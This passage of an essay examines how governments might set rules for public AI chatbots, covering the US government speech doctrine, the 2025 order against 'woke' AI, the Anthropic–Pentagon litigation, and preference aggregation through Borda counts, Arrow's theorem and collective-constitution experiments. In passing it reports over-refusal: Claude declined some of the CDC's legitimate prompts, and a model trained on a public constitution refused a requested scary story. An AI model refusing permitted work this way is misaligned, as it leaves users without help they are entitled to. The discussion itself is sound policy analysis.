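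Cases are hard when private people express themselves in a place the government provides. In *Shurtleff*, as reprinted in Barnett and Blackman's *Constitutional Law* (2022), the Court named three kinds of evidence: the history of that form of expression, whom the public is likely to see as the speaker, and how far the government shaped or controlled the message. Four cases show how the Court has weighed this evidence.

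| Case | History | Public perception | Government control | Government speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summum* (2009): donated monuments in a city park | Governments have long spoken through monuments | People associate monuments with the park's owner | The city chose which to accept | Yes |
| *Walker* (2015): special designs for Texas number plates | States have long put messages on plates | Plates carry the state's name | Texas approved each design | Yes |
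| *Matal v. Tam* (2017): registered trademarks | No tradition of official messages | People do not take trademarks for official messages | Officials reviewed trademarks but did not write them | No |
| *Shurtleff* (2022): private groups' flags outside Boston's city hall | Flags there usually speak for the city | Unclear | The city had never refused a request before | No |

The Supreme Court let Texas refuse a license plate with a Confederate flag in *Walker*, but in *Tam* it held that the government could not refuse to register the trademark The Slants, the name an Asian American rock band chose to reclaim a slur. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that if trademarks were government speech, the government would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". He also warned that officials could silence views they disliked by putting an official seal on private speech.

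The Supreme Court does not weigh these factors by a fixed formula. *Shurtleff* rested mainly on Boston's lack of control, according to *First Amendment Leading Case* (2022), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review. The Boston Bar Association's *Supreme Court Muddies the Waters Around the Government Speech Doctrine* points out that this is hard to reconcile with *Tam*, in which officials had about as much control as in *Walker*, and the other two factors decided the case.

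### A public chatbot and an internal tool

Suppose the Social Security Administration runs a chatbot that explains the public pensions it pays. Agencies have long answered such questions with leaflets and telephone lines, and people would take the chatbot's answers to be the agency's. The agency's control over those answers is less clear, because a company trained the model and no official approves each reply. A court might compare this with Boston's practice of approving flags without asking what they meant.

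But the Boston flags carried private groups' own messages, and nobody uses the pensions chatbot to address the public on their own behalf. A court would probably call its answers government speech, especially if the agency wrote the system prompt, tested the answers and corrected mistakes. A citizen could not then use the free speech clause to demand that the chatbot include arguments for privatising pensions.

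The result would probably change if the chatbot helped citizens express their own views. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. If an agency offered a tool that helped only the rule's supporters draft comments, an opponent would have a strong claim of viewpoint discrimination. Calling the drafts government speech would be the kind of misuse Alito warned about.

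The doctrine hardly matters for a model that officials use to summarise files. The public does not see the summaries, and the agency, as a customer choosing equipment, can demand balance just as it demands accuracy. Vought's memorandum recognises that the need for neutrality varies, since it will probably matter less in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

A neutral model can still be useless to an official if it refuses the official's prompts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Testing the model with prompt pairs on party politics would not have detected this problem. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it, and that nothing in the record indicated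 that the agency suspected malice.

The terms the government can set as a customer are also limited. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make HIV funding conditional on a group adopting a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition affected what groups said outside the funded programme. By analogy, an agency can set terms for the model it buys, but it would have trouble defending a contract that required the same answers in the company's public app.

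### What the state may say about religion

Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions religion. The main limit comes from the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which forbids the government to establish a religion and applies to the government's own speech. In *Summum*, a Utah city displayed a donated monument of the Ten Commandments but refused a monument of the Seven Aphorisms from Summum, a small religious group. The group lost its free speech claim, but it had not argued that the city was favouring a religion, so the Court did not decide whether it was.

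Since 2022 the Supreme Court has interpreted the clause mainly through historical practice. This approach permits ceremonial religion, such as the prayers that open sessions of Congress. It does not allow the government to prefer one denomination to another, a rule the Court unanimously reaffirmed in 2025. An agency's chatbot could probably wish a user a merry Christmas, but it could not teach the resurrection as fact or recommend one church over another.

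American courts, unlike Indian ones, refuse to decide what a religion requires, and generally ask only whether the believer is sincere. If a Muslim woman asks a State Department assistant whether her religion requires a headscarf in her passport photograph, the assistant should answer much as the Indian examination board's assistant would. It should start with the official rule, which permits religious head coverings if the applicant signs a statement about them. American law would probably let the assistant describe Muslims' differing views too, because the Supreme Court has long allowed public schools to teach about religion.

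### Should the president's officials define neutrality?

The case for the rules is that citizens of every party pay for federal models, and few would accept a tool that quietly favoured the other side. There is some evidence of a slant. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post test on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, and never gave a right-leaning view alone. Such a test measures which side an answer favours, so it cannot distinguish a biased answer from a correct one that happens to suit the left. On questions of value, though, a public buyer has fair reason to worry about the imbalance.

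Critics object that the executive decides what counts as ideological. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for content that officials have decided to reject. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that GSA's softer clause left less room for political abuse, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Both groups had joined EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, in asking GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles.

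Defenders can reply that every customer has to judge whether the goods match the contract, and that voters can remove a president but not a software company's board. A vendor can also challenge a termination in court. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the government should buy whatever companies offer, but it is less convincing as a defense of vague wording, because a vendor that doesn't know what "ideological" means will probably change an answer rather than sue one of its largest customers.

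The order also takes sides on DEI, which it calls "pervasive and destructive" and defines to include the incorporation of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Some claims about these concepts can be tested. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American employers. They reported in 2022 that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about 2 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, and called this systemic discrimination. A truthful model should report the result, but a nervous vendor might train it to avoid the subject.

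Supporters of the order could answer that it targets models that assume such theories, not models that report evidence for them. They could also point out that the budget office dropped DEI from its wording of the principle. Both replies partly answer the objection, but the order is still in force with its definition of DEI intact, and vendors' lawyers will take that definition into account.

Pressure on vendors might also change what private users see. At the signing, Trump said, "I encourage all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and a company can build a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security users. But separate versions cost money,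 so a smaller company may prefer to train one model that satisfies its most demanding customer. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies have changed their public models in response. Researchers could start by comparing those models before and after each company accepted the federal terms.

### A factual dispute and a moral one

The question "Who won the 2020 presidential election?" has a factual answer, which is Joe Biden. Trump, who signed the order, still claims that he won. As with the question about Gujarat, the head of the government has a personal stake in the answer.

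Truth-seeking requires the model to name Biden as the winner of the 2020 election. Neutrality, in the Energy Department's wording, requires default answers that do not disadvantage any viewpoint, and the belief that Trump won is a viewpoint. Testing with paired prompts makes the conflict worse. If a tester asks for the evidence that Biden won and then for the evidence that Trump won, an honest model will give a much stronger answer to the first request, and an automated test could count the difference as bias.

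Neither the order nor the memorandum ranks the two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality. Truth-seeking should take priority, and neutrality should govern only what the evidence leaves open. The model can add that many Republicans doubt the result, since that is a fact about public opinion.

Facts about pregnancy and the law do not settle the question "Is abortion wrong?", so truth-seeking gives little guidance. Neutrality is useful here, and means that the model should present the main positions in terms that their supporters would recognise. The model should also choose its words carefully, because "fetus" and "unborn child" each sound partisan to some people.

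The order requires neutrality on only some moral questions. One of its examples of bias is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone (refer to them as the wrong gender) even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order treats this moral judgment as obviously mistaken. Most people would agree, just as they would want a public chatbot to state that slavery was wrong. Some moral questions are settled enough for a government's model to answer, but the order gives no method for identifying them, so vendors have to guess which ones officials consider settled.

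### In court

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have challenged Executive Order 14319 in court, and no agency appeared to have ended a contract under it. Courts are considering related orders. An appeals court lifted a block on two earlier orders, which many lawsuits had attacked as unconstitutionally vague, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block*. Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal* reports that nineteen states and Washington, D.C., have sued over a March 2026 order on contractors' diversity practices.

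The most relevant judgments concern a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and the company refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every agency to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

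Two courts disagreed about the reason for these measures. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling two to one on a designation made under a different statute, found that the government had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The third judge thought the statute did not authorise the designation and did not rule on the free speech question, as Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports.

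Neither judgment prevents an agency from refusing a model whose terms or behaviour it dislikes. The district court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its vendor, but objected to penalties that went far beyond losing a contract. If that reasoning stands, an agency could reject a model for its slanted answers but could not blacklist the company for criticising the neutrality rules. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in late November that the court would probably grant the request.

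## Writing the rules by adding up preferences

A government that doesn't want officials or engineers alone to decide what a public model may say could ask many people and combine their answers by a fixed formula, a method called preference aggregation. Developers already do a version of this whenever they train a model on people's ratings, though they rarely call it a vote. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also run larger experiments, and Meta's included more than a thousand raters in India.

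### How ratings become behaviour

In preference training, the developer has to turn thousands of choices between pairs of answers into a score for any answer the model might give. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score, u:

> probability that a rater prefers A to B = exp(u(A)) ÷ [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 50 per cent. If the first scores one point higher, the probability is about 73 per cent, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. The developer trains a reward model to assign the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely, then adjusts the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often.

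The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single true score. If 73 per cent of choices favour A, A scores one point higher than B, whether all the raters were slightly unsure or 73 per cent were certain of A and the rest were certain of B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when raters disagree and the reward model doesn't know who gave which rating. They proved that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The Borda count comes from an old voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets points for every rival placed below them. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers that come up equally often and a reward model that can learn any set of scores. Real training only approximates these conditions,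 so the Borda count is a good but inexact guide to what pooling ratings does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for students with low incomes. The company trains the chatbot on their pooled ratings, so the chatbot mentions the grants less. This saves the majority a little time but may keep a poor student out of college. The same could happen in India with scholarships for Dalit students. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much depends on it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

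They also proposed a partial remedy, a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which shows developers where raters disagree. They tested it on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 13 per cent for a version that marked down disputed answers. But applied to religion, the same caution would steer a model away from anything that a sizeable group dislikes, and the model would probably refuse more often. A government might do better to use the ranges to find the questions that people should discuss.

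### A vote on a comic verse

Suppose 100 citizens rank three responses to the student who wants a comic verse about a sacred figure, and the law allows the verse. The assistant could write the verse, write a gentle version or refuse. A response gets two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| Response | Rank given by 60 citizens | Rank given by 40 citizens | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
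| Write it | 1st | 3rd | 120 |
| Gentle version | 2nd | 1st | 140 |
| Refuse | 3rd | 2nd | 40 |

A majority prefers writing the verse to either writing the gentle version or refusing, by 60 to 40 in each case. But the gentle version has the most Borda points, so a reward model trained on these citizens' pooled choices would favour it. That result is defensible because nobody ranks the gentle version last.

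If the ballot leaves out "refuse", writing the verse beats the gentle version by 60 points to 40. All 100 citizens prefer the gentle version to refusing, so refusing could not have won, but including it changed the winner. In preference training, the developer's software produces the answers that raters compare, so the raters don't choose the ballot.

The majority could also win by lying. If 21 of the 60 pretend to prefer a refusal over the gentle version, the gentle version drops to 119 points and writing the verse wins with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences whenever a developer pools their choices. An organised religious or political group could take advantage of this, especially if the ratings were open to volunteers.

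Some rules try to protect minorities by counting groups as well as individuals. One picks the response whose support in its least favourable group is highest, which protects whichever group would be worst off. Polis, an online tool in which participants vote on each other's short statements, uses a measure called group-aware consensus:

> group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees × … and so on for every group

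The score runs from 0 to 1, and a statement that one group entirely rejects scores 0 however popular it is elsewhere. Take just the two leading responses, and assume that each citizen agrees only with the one they prefer. The result then depends on how someone divides the 100 people into groups:

| Division | Support for writing it | Support for the gentle version | Consensus scores | Winner under both rules |
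|---|---|---|---|---|
| By faith (80 and 20 people) | 70% and 20% | 30% and 80% | 0.14 and 0.24 | Gentle version |
| By language (50 and 50) | 60% and 60% | 40% and 40% | 0.36 and 0.16 | Write it |
| By opinion (60 and 40) | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 0 and 0 | Neither |

People's preferences are the same in every row. A civil servant who picks "faith" or "language" from a menu settles the question, perhaps without noticing.

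Polis groups people by how they vote on statements. This avoids having to decide whether faith or language matters more, but it also means the most divisive statements almost always fail. The method is better at finding compromises. If people may agree with any response they could live with, and all 100 could live with the gentle version, that version scores 1 however people are grouped.

The score also falls as the number of groups grows. A rule that 85 per cent of each group supports scores 0.72 with two groups but only 0.20 with ten. A threshold that works in a country with two main groups could leave India with hardly any rules.

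### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the last century that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and the method must turn any possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, lists four conditions that no such method can satisfy together:

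- Transitivity: if the collective ranking puts writing the verse above the gentle version, and the gentle version above refusing, it also puts writing the verse above refusing.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers the gentle version to refusing, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
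- Non-dictatorship: no single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count violates independence. The 21 citizens who lied changed only where they ranked refusing. Nobody changed whether they preferred writing the verse or the gentle version, yet the collective order of those two reversed.

Majority votes on each pair of options satisfy independence but can violate transitivity. Suppose a third of citizens rank the responses as write, gentle, refuse; a third as gentle, refuse, write; and a third as refuse, write, gentle. Then two thirds prefer writing the verse over the gentle version, two thirds prefer the gentle version over refusing, and two thirds prefer refusing over writing the verse, so every response loses to another. Letting one minister decide everything satisfies the other three conditions but is a dictatorship.

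Gârbacea concedes that Arrow's theorem doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because it is about rankings and a reward model produces continuous scores. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, since the scores come from comparisons, which contain no direct information about how strongly people feel.

Arrow's result undermines any developer's claim that a formula simply measures what the public wants, because somebody chose which condition to give up, and that choice sometimes decides the outcome. People who treat the result as proof that collective choice is meaningless go too far, since parliaments and elections face the same theorem, and voters' rankings are often similar enough to avoid a cycle.

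### An American constitution by vote

In the best-documented attempt to write a model's rules this way, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools couldn't match it by race. The organisers also excluded anyone who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced too many useless answers.

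Participants used Polis to propose 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that training could not meet. The software found two opinion groups. The organisers then selected statements in descending order of group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements to produce a public constitution of 75 principles.

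About half of the public constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The constitution's 75 principles do not include two of the organisers' example statements, on respecting non-Western perspectives and putting marginalised communities' needs first. Participants split over whether the common good should come before individual liberty, so the constitution takes no position on that. It also does not rank its principles, which left the model to settle any conflict between them.

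Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored almost identically on general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability and religion. It gave the evidence that the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to take a view. It also refused political questions more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

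Public input could make over-refusal worse. The public constitution included the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote it. Few of the people who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary are likely to have been thinking of ghost stories. A principle such as "be respectful of religion" could similarly lead a model to refuse to write an affectionate verse about Krishna.

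The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and these comparisons of individual answers are only illustrations. The bias result is stronger because the two models differed only in the text of their constitutions.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because a rule needed broad support in both opinion groups. But this requirement protects only minorities large enough to form their own group. The smaller group had about 386 people (the published sizes of the two groups add up to more than 1,002, so these numbers are approximate). If 30 of them belonged to one religious community and rejected a rule that everyone else accepted, the rule would still score 0.92. Group-aware consensus can also keep out a rule that a large group dislikes, but it can't add one that a small group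 needs and others don't care about.

### Global input on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, to find out where the public disagreed with its Model Spec (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

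A language model then ranked the same answers by its reading of the Model Spec. Its rankings matched participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These are the kinds of subjects that divide citizens, so the high average is less reassuring for a government than it looks. The figure also depends on how one model interpreted the Spec, as OpenAI acknowledges.

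Researchers and a second automated process turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt, so the public's rankings were advisory. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company agreed to allow political content written for a broad audience, declined to allow political content tailored to particular groups and put off a decision on erotica. OpenAI had reasons for caution that participants could not have weighed, such as the risk of mass political manipulation.

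OpenAI did not ask participants whether the amendments reflected what they meant. It also published no test of whether its models behaved differently afterwards, so outsiders can tell only that the text changed.

### Raters in five countries

Meta's project concerned the options people are given to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw four possible answers to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had written some of the answers to reflect opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely in every country. On these requests, differences within countries mattered much more than differences between them, which is further evidence against treating "Indian values" as one thing.

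The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular answers and individual self-expression, and their answers covered the preferences of only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. Someone who is grieving might want to hear about faith, but their ratings can't show this if none of the candidate answers mentions it.

To fix this, they asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of ballots with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. They also fine-tuned models towards particular sets of values. After training on ordinary ballots, a model's answers fitted the chosen values better than the original model's only about half the time, which is close to chance. With the more varied ballots, this rose to between 70 and 90 per cent. These tests used prompts from an older dataset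 and a language model as the rater, so they show that better ballots can make models much easier to steer, but they don't show what people in five countries would teach a model.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Of these raters, 1,192 were from India, more than from any other country. Among the Indian raters, 69 per cent were men, 74 per cent were under 35 and about 82 per cent had completed at least a post-secondary course. They worked in Hindi or English, but all had to read instructions in English. In a smaller, balanced set of 775 Indians, 54 per cent were men. The published tables classify the Indian raters as Indo-Aryan, Dravidian or other but do not give caste or religion, so nobody can use them to balance the set by religion.

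The dataset is also weak on the subjects where a public model most needs guidance. The researchers used a model to draft their standard prompts and told it to avoid politics, hate speech and human rights. Raters could raise religion and politics in their own prompts, but each person wrote different ones, so they are much less useful for comparing how a Muslim and a Hindu view the same answer. Meta has released the data, and the study does not report training any model on it.

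### What a formula does well

Counting preferences has advantages over relying on the judgment of a company or a minister. It can bring up concerns that experts missed, as when the American public raised disability. It also gives everyone in the sample the same weight, including people who would never write to a ministry or join a campaign.

A formula is also explicit. Huang and colleagues published their votes and code, so a critic who thinks 0.723 is too strict can try another number and see which rules would be included. Nobody can do this with an American official's sense of what counts as "ideological". A government could also repeat the exercise every year to see whether opinion had changed. And rankings of actual answers are harder to misunderstand than approval of general principles, which is all the Swiss survey on the Apertus charter collected.

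These advantages are greatest where people's preferences are mild and nobody has a right to a particular answer. A poll of users will settle how long a reply should be, or whether it should open with a greeting, better than a committee will. That may not be true when the result governs how a model speaks about a minority. In any case, a rule's popularity doesn't establish that anyone had the authority to run the vote.

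### Permanent minorities

People accept losing a vote partly because they may win the next one. Members of a small religious community have little hope of winning a vote on how a model should describe their faith. A perfectly representative sample of 1,000 Indians would include about 17 Sikhs, and the other 983 people would decide how much mockery of Guru Nanak is acceptable.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that a majority's wish to exclude others can produce unjust outcomes. It suggests giving extra weight to people who are worse off, aiming for more equal outcomes, or looking for norms everyone could agree to. The last option is hardly aggregation, because it depends on the reasons people can offer each other.

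Defenders of aggregation can reply that elections have constitutional limits and that a model's rules could too. The government might require equal treatment of all faiths and let ratings decide the rest. This would work, but the fixed limits would then decide most of the hard questions.

Equal weight for each person may not fit Indian ideas of fairness either, since India reserves places for historically excluded communities. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) argues that fairness measures for language technology in India should respect this tradition of restorative justice. A rating scheme could likewise reserve places for Dalits, though someone would again have to decide which groups qualify.

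A national average can also hide errors that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent prefer option A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts that 50 per cent prefer A overall.

### Preferences shaped by hierarchy

Aggregation takes people's stated preferences as they are, but some preferences are adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted them to what they think they can get. A Dalit woman who has dealt with rude officials all her life might sincerely rate a curt reply from a government chatbot as good, and a model trained on her rating would learn to be curt to her.

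Ghoshal, Brandao and Abu-Salma (2025) examine this problem for Dalits and for Adivasis, India's indigenous communities, in *Value Alignment in the Global South*. They argue that entrenched hierarchies affect how far people in these communities can work out and express their own values, so the usual ways of collecting preferences fail them. Their alternative draws on B.R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who chaired the committee that drafted India's Constitution, and on the economist Amartya Sen. It uses detailed local scenarios instead of abstract questions, and India's publicly funded AI programmes would help write the scenarios. They propose a framework but do not measure how much hierarchy distorts ratings.

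People may also know what they want but not feel free to say it. Civic and Responsible AI's *AI and the Global South* summarises interviews with 18 AI practitioners in India, in which researchers found that caste-marginalised staff who spoke of correcting past injustice had their views silenced. These were professionals in companies and universities, and paid raters with less security would probably not speak more freely.

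This objection can be dangerous if taken too far. If an expert may discount what Dalits say because hierarchy has shaped it, the expert's views replace theirs, and the hierarchy has shaped the expert too. It is better to count what people say but change how they are asked. They should first be able to discuss the questions with others from their own community, with facilitators they trust, and their answers should be kept private from employers and neighbours.

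### Who does the rating

Many of the people whose views matter most never appear in the data. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* reports that its researchers could not collect reliable data on caste stereotypes, possibly because the annotators knew too little about marginalised groups. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), which presents a collection of training data for Indian languages, reports that most contributors to its conversation data came from Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu, and very few from the north-east.

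Statisticians can correct for some gaps by giving more weight to under-represented people, but not for a characteristic that nobody recorded or for people who never took part. A government that recorded each rater's caste and religion could check the balance, but it would also hold a sensitive list, so an independent body should probably keep that list. Recruitment would have to change too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* recommends building relationships with local organisations instead of just buying labelled data.

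### Preferences about what others may read

Another problem, which better sampling would not solve, is that some preferences are about what other people should have. The student wants a verse for her magazine, and some of the 40 citizens who rank it last will never read it but don't want her to have it. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes external preferences, and argued that counting them lets people's views about how others should live outweigh the claims of those others.

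Sen found in 1970 that a rule that always follows unanimous preferences can't also guarantee each person a small private sphere. His example was a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that Britain had banned for obscenity. A prudish man would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, to shock him, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

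Some objections to the verse should count. Publication affects other people, and a poem that urges readers to boycott Muslim shops harms the shopkeepers whether or not they see it. But a rating doesn't distinguish a fear of harm from a distaste for other people's jokes. Raters in Community Alignment were instructed to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences, which makes sense for studying taste but doesn't help here. A government could ask both "Would you want this answer yourself?" and "Should the assistant give it to an adult who asks for it?" People will often answer these questions differently, and only the second is relevant to whether the assistant should refuse.

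### Giving each user a different model

Personalisation seems to avoid the problem. Gârbacea argues that if 60 per cent of people like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful ones, a model should learn which style each person prefers instead of being direct with everyone. She would keep common safety limits and let the rest vary. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) reaches a similar position from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the idea in Indian philosophy that duties depend on a person's particular circumstances. It suggests that communities could create small add-ons that adjust a shared model to their values.

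Letting each user personalize the assistant is often the right answer for a company's app. A devout user can have a devotional assistant and an atheist an irreverent one, and neither has to outvote the other. A public service can do the same with tone, letting people choose a formal or friendly style, simpler words, more examples or a religious greeting, because one citizen's choice doesn't affect the others.

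Facts are different. If an assistant called the violence in Gujarat a pogrom when talking to Muslims and a riot when talking to Hindus, the state would be giving two accounts of the same deaths. This might please more users than any single answer could, but people who compared their answers would have good reason to distrust both.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims. A model can cover the range of views people hold, follow a perspective the user specifies, or reproduce how common each view is. The first suits an office that explains a dispute, and the second suits a university's writing aid when a student has asked for one side's case. Reproducing frequencies would be absurd for either. If 30 per cent of citizens used the word "pogrom", the office would use it in three replies out of ten, and citizens would get one wording or the other by luck.

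Rights leave even less room for personalisation. An examination rule on headscarves has to be the same for every candidate in the same position. A candidate's circumstances can change the answer, for instance if she needs an exemption, but her preferences can't, and neither can a guess about what people like her usually want. If an assistant tells poorer applicants less about appeals because they rarely ask about them, that personalisation denies them a remedy.

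Personalisation also requires information about the user, which is more sensitive when the state holds it. Indian surnames often indicate caste or religion, so a model could treat people differently even if nobody had entered those details. A government assistant should adapt only to settings that users chose and can see and delete. This would rule out much of what makes commercial personalisation convenient, but the restriction is justified because a citizen can stop using a company's app far more easily than she can avoid the office that pays her pension.

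## Writing the rules by legitimate authority

A rule's legitimacy depends on who made it and how, not on its quality or popularity. People pay taxes they think unfair because they accept that Parliament may set them, and they would ignore a fairer tax code that a software company posted online. A survey can therefore establish which rule for a public model is most popular, but not who was entitled to make it.

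### The argument and its objections

The case for legitimate rules runs as follows:

1. A state may exercise power over citizens only under rules that they have authorised or could reasonably accept.
2. A public model's refusals and descriptions are an exercise of that power.
3. Popularity alone does not authorise a rule.
4. So the rules need a public process that citizens can contest, run by a body whose authority they recognise.

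Someone who doubts that rules need authorisation would simply let experts choose good ones. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) take this option seriously in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. Experts who are uncertain about ethics could give each moral theory a probability, score each option under each theory, and choose the option with the highest expected score. Suppose they give 60 per cent to a theory that scores writing an irreverent verse at 5 and 40 per cent to one that scores it at −10, and both theories score refusing at 0. The expected score for writing the verse is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × −10) = −1, so the model refuses.

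But people with other beliefs would start from other probabilities. An atheist student, for example, has no more reason to accept the experts' 40 per cent than the doctrine it is based on. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that even someone who had found the true morality probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into AI would impose it on people who remained unpersuaded.

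A refusal is less clearly an exercise of power. Steingrüber and Baum point out that an assistant that won't order meat for you coerces you only if you can't easily buy meat some other way. A supermarket that sells only vegan food coerces nobody. By the same reasoning, a ministry's assistant doesn't coerce a student by refusing a request, because the student can open another app.

Sometimes, though, people have no other app to use, as when a pensioner can deal with an office in her own language only through its chatbot. Coercion also isn't the only kind of power. An office that called the killings of 1984 a "disturbance" in every reply would force nobody to do anything, but it would be using public authority to decide how the state remembers the dead. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, warns that models which spread particular moral vocabularies through public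 debate could become a new form of domination. The objection does show that some tools need less authorisation than others, since a tool that translates files for officials has much less power over citizens than one that tells them whether they can appeal.

A majority can choose a government, but its preference alone doesn't give it the authority to choose how a chatbot describes a riot. Gabriel accepts that voting can make principles binding, because people have then actively endorsed them. An election also follows rules fixed in advance, every adult may take part, and courts can strike down what the winners do. The Indians who rated answers for Meta were saying which replies they liked, and no law had authorized them to decide anything for anyone else.

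An elected government could accept all three premises and still think the conclusion excessive, because voters have already authorised ministers to run public services, and ministers don't convene an assembly to approve a leaflet about pensions. That is reasonable for leaflets, which journalists and the opposition can read, but a model's rules affect millions of private replies, some about the government's own record. For most tools, publishing the rules, inviting comments and offering an appeal would probably be enough.

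Steingrüber and Baum also raise the problem that democratic procedures are circular: they depend on norms such as equal votes, which some people reject, so they can't justify themselves. India can start from its Constitution, which already guarantees equal votes, but that guarantee needs justifying too. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little to guide a model. This is a good reason to seek agreement on who decides, and within what limits, instead of on every rule.

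### Reasons that people of different faiths can accept

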